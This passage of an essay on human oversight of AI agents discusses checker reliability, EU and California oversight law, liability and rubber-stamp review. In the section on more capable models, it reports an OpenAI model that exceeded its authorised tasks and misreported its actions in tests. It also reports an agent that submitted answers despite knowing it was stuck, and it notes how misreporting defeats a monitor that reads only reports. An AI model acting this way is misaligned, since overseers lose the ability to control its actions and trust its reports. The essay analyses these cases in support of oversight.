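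The checker can be software once someone has shown that it works, but any checker has to be reliable. In the paper's example, an agent takes 100 steps at 95% reliability, and a checker reviews the work every 13 steps and fixes 99% of faulty runs. The chance that all eight checks leave the work correct is then at least 96%. If the checker fixed only 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's experiment, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 1%. Approving a command is a different task from reviewing 13 steps of work, but regular checks clearly help little if the checker misses most errors.

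Better agents need fewer routine checks, but the formula does not cover how often someone must authorise a new goal. If the agency changes its deadlines twice a year, someone has to approve both changes, however reliable the agent is. The number of approvals could rise if a better agent proposes more changes worth considering.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers can require a person to oversee an AI system, however capable it is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to stay aware of automation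 bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control. For other systems, one person might supervise thousands of decisions if the risks allowed it.

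These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but a separate rule covers those meant for public authorities. The listed areas include eligibility for public benefits, so an agent that suspended payments would probably count as high-risk, while one that only reworded letters might not.

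California has a stricter rule for disciplining and firing workers. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person can't corroborate it. The law doesn't define "primarily relies".

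The reviewer may use the same data as the system. An earlier version of the bill required her to investigate independently, according to a California Legislature analysis. Dropping that requirement weakens the check, because agreement based on the same productivity figures adds little evidence, as in Amin and colleagues' X-ray example. The reviewer might discover that the worker was in hospital that week, but only if she looks beyond the figures.

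The law is meant to preserve human control as well as accuracy. Its author, Jerry McNerney, said in a California Senate press release that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans". Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. An employer or hospital couldn't comply just by showing its model outperformed every manager or doctor. But legislators can repeal such laws, and a long record of good automated decisions would give them a reason to.

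### Who answers for a mistake

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Li and colleagues recount. The chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline didn't allow this.

The ruling held the airline liable for what its chatbot told passengers, but it didn't require a person to check those answers. A company can accept liability and pay for the mistakes. Suppose one in 500 of the agent's letters contains a mistake that costs the agency $1,000 in compensation, or an average of $2 a letter. If the caseworker costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each letter, her review costs $5 a letter. The agency would lose money on her even if she caught every mistake. Liability is a reason to keep her only if mistakes are frequent or expensive enough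 to justify the cost of her review, so this reason gets weaker as the agent improves.

Rules often require a particular person to sign off on medical decisions or the release of safety-critical equipment. An organisation might then value the signer mainly because she can take the blame. Li and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the blame for a system she had little power to control. Her signature may protect the organisation without helping the patient.

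### Overseers who can't oversee

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they call for. Requiring it can also do harm, because an agency can adopt a bad algorithm, point to the overseer as a safeguard and avoid responsibility when the algorithm fails. The people who approved most of the planted dangerous commands fit his argument. Article 14 is meant to address automation bias by keeping overseers aware of it, but people can know about a bias and still have it.

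Article 26 of the European rules requires overseers to have training and the power to intervene, among other things, but it doesn't set how many errors they must catch. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

An overseer can be useful without spotting errors in a stream of output. If 200 claimants complain in one week that their payments have stopped, the caseworker can halt the agent even if she never noticed a bad letter. Article 14 requires providers to make this possible. But halting the agent helps only after some people have suffered, and software could also do it when complaints rise.

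Green's objection therefore still holds for checks meant to prevent harm. He proposes that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Li and colleagues similarly want organisations to measure how well their checks correct errors in the setup they actually use. An agency could then fail its legal duty, for example if its overseers missed most of the errors in a test.

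### When a more capable model is less trustworthy

An agent may be able to judge what the agency permits but not act on that judgment. Similarly, Claude sometimes noted on HiL-Bench that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in internal tests to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". OpenAI gave no new release date at the time, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

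The model whose release OpenAI cancelled was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model does what people want, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily at an obstacle. A model that has learned to persist could treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get around.

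This evidence comes from one model, which its developer tested against the developer's own standard. The press accounts don't show whether the model misjudged its limits or recognised them and exceeded them anyway. Testers could find out by asking it separately whether each action was within its authority. If it usually answered correctly but still took the forbidden actions, improving its judgment wouldn't solve the problem.

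An agency can't assume that a new model deserves the trust it placed in the old one. Cognizant, a technology services company, has people approve the transactions its AI agents start. Its chief AI officer says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that the company delegates more as its trust grows. An agency that relaxed its checks after a good year with GPT-6 Astra would need to tighten them again before switching to a successor like GPT-6.1.

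Distrust of an agent is a reason to control it from outside, but software can provide much of that control. If the agent misreports its actions, a monitor that reads only its reports can't distinguish good runs from bad ones, as with the alias. The agency can keep logs that the agent can't edit and block the agent's access to the payment system. Someone still has to decide how much access each new model gets, and the agency could hand that decision to another AI system only if it already trusted that system.

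### Deciding or signing

Suppose the caseworker now contributes only her authority. If the agent applies the agency's rules as well as she does, her signature makes a routine letter official without improving it. When they disagree, she will be wrong about as often as the agent. In a TechTarget interview, the consultant Dan Leiva compares the way companies talk about a human in the loop to asking people to sign a form that nobody reads.

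Choosing the deadline is different. A perfect forecast might show that a 14-day deadline would close most cases two weeks sooner but cut off 300 people who couldn't get their documents in time. Someone would still have to decide whether that is acceptable. She would be exercising judgment in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's sense, because she would have to work out how much each outcome matters. The agent might predict her choice, but if she changed her mind, the prediction would be wrong and her new decision would stand.

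Li and colleagues cite an account of meaningful human control that helps separate the two cases. It requires that the system respond to human reasons and that someone who understands the system can be held accountable for what it does. By that standard, an officer is merely signing if nothing she could learn or think would change the outcome. Regulators are also starting to consider more than who signs. According to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance looks at how much an employer's system actually influences a decision, so the system may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

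Leiva says an overseer must be able to stop a system without being penalised. The overseer must also know enough to see when to stop it. If the agent drafts the options, forecasts their effects and recommends one, an officer who has never handled a claim has little basis for rejecting the recommendation. She needs to understand the choice well enough to explain it to a claimant or a court, though she doesn't need to be better than the agent. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that this person "needs a real job". The caseworker's job could be to decide a few rules a year, with enough time to question the agent's forecasts and ask claimants how the rules would affect them.
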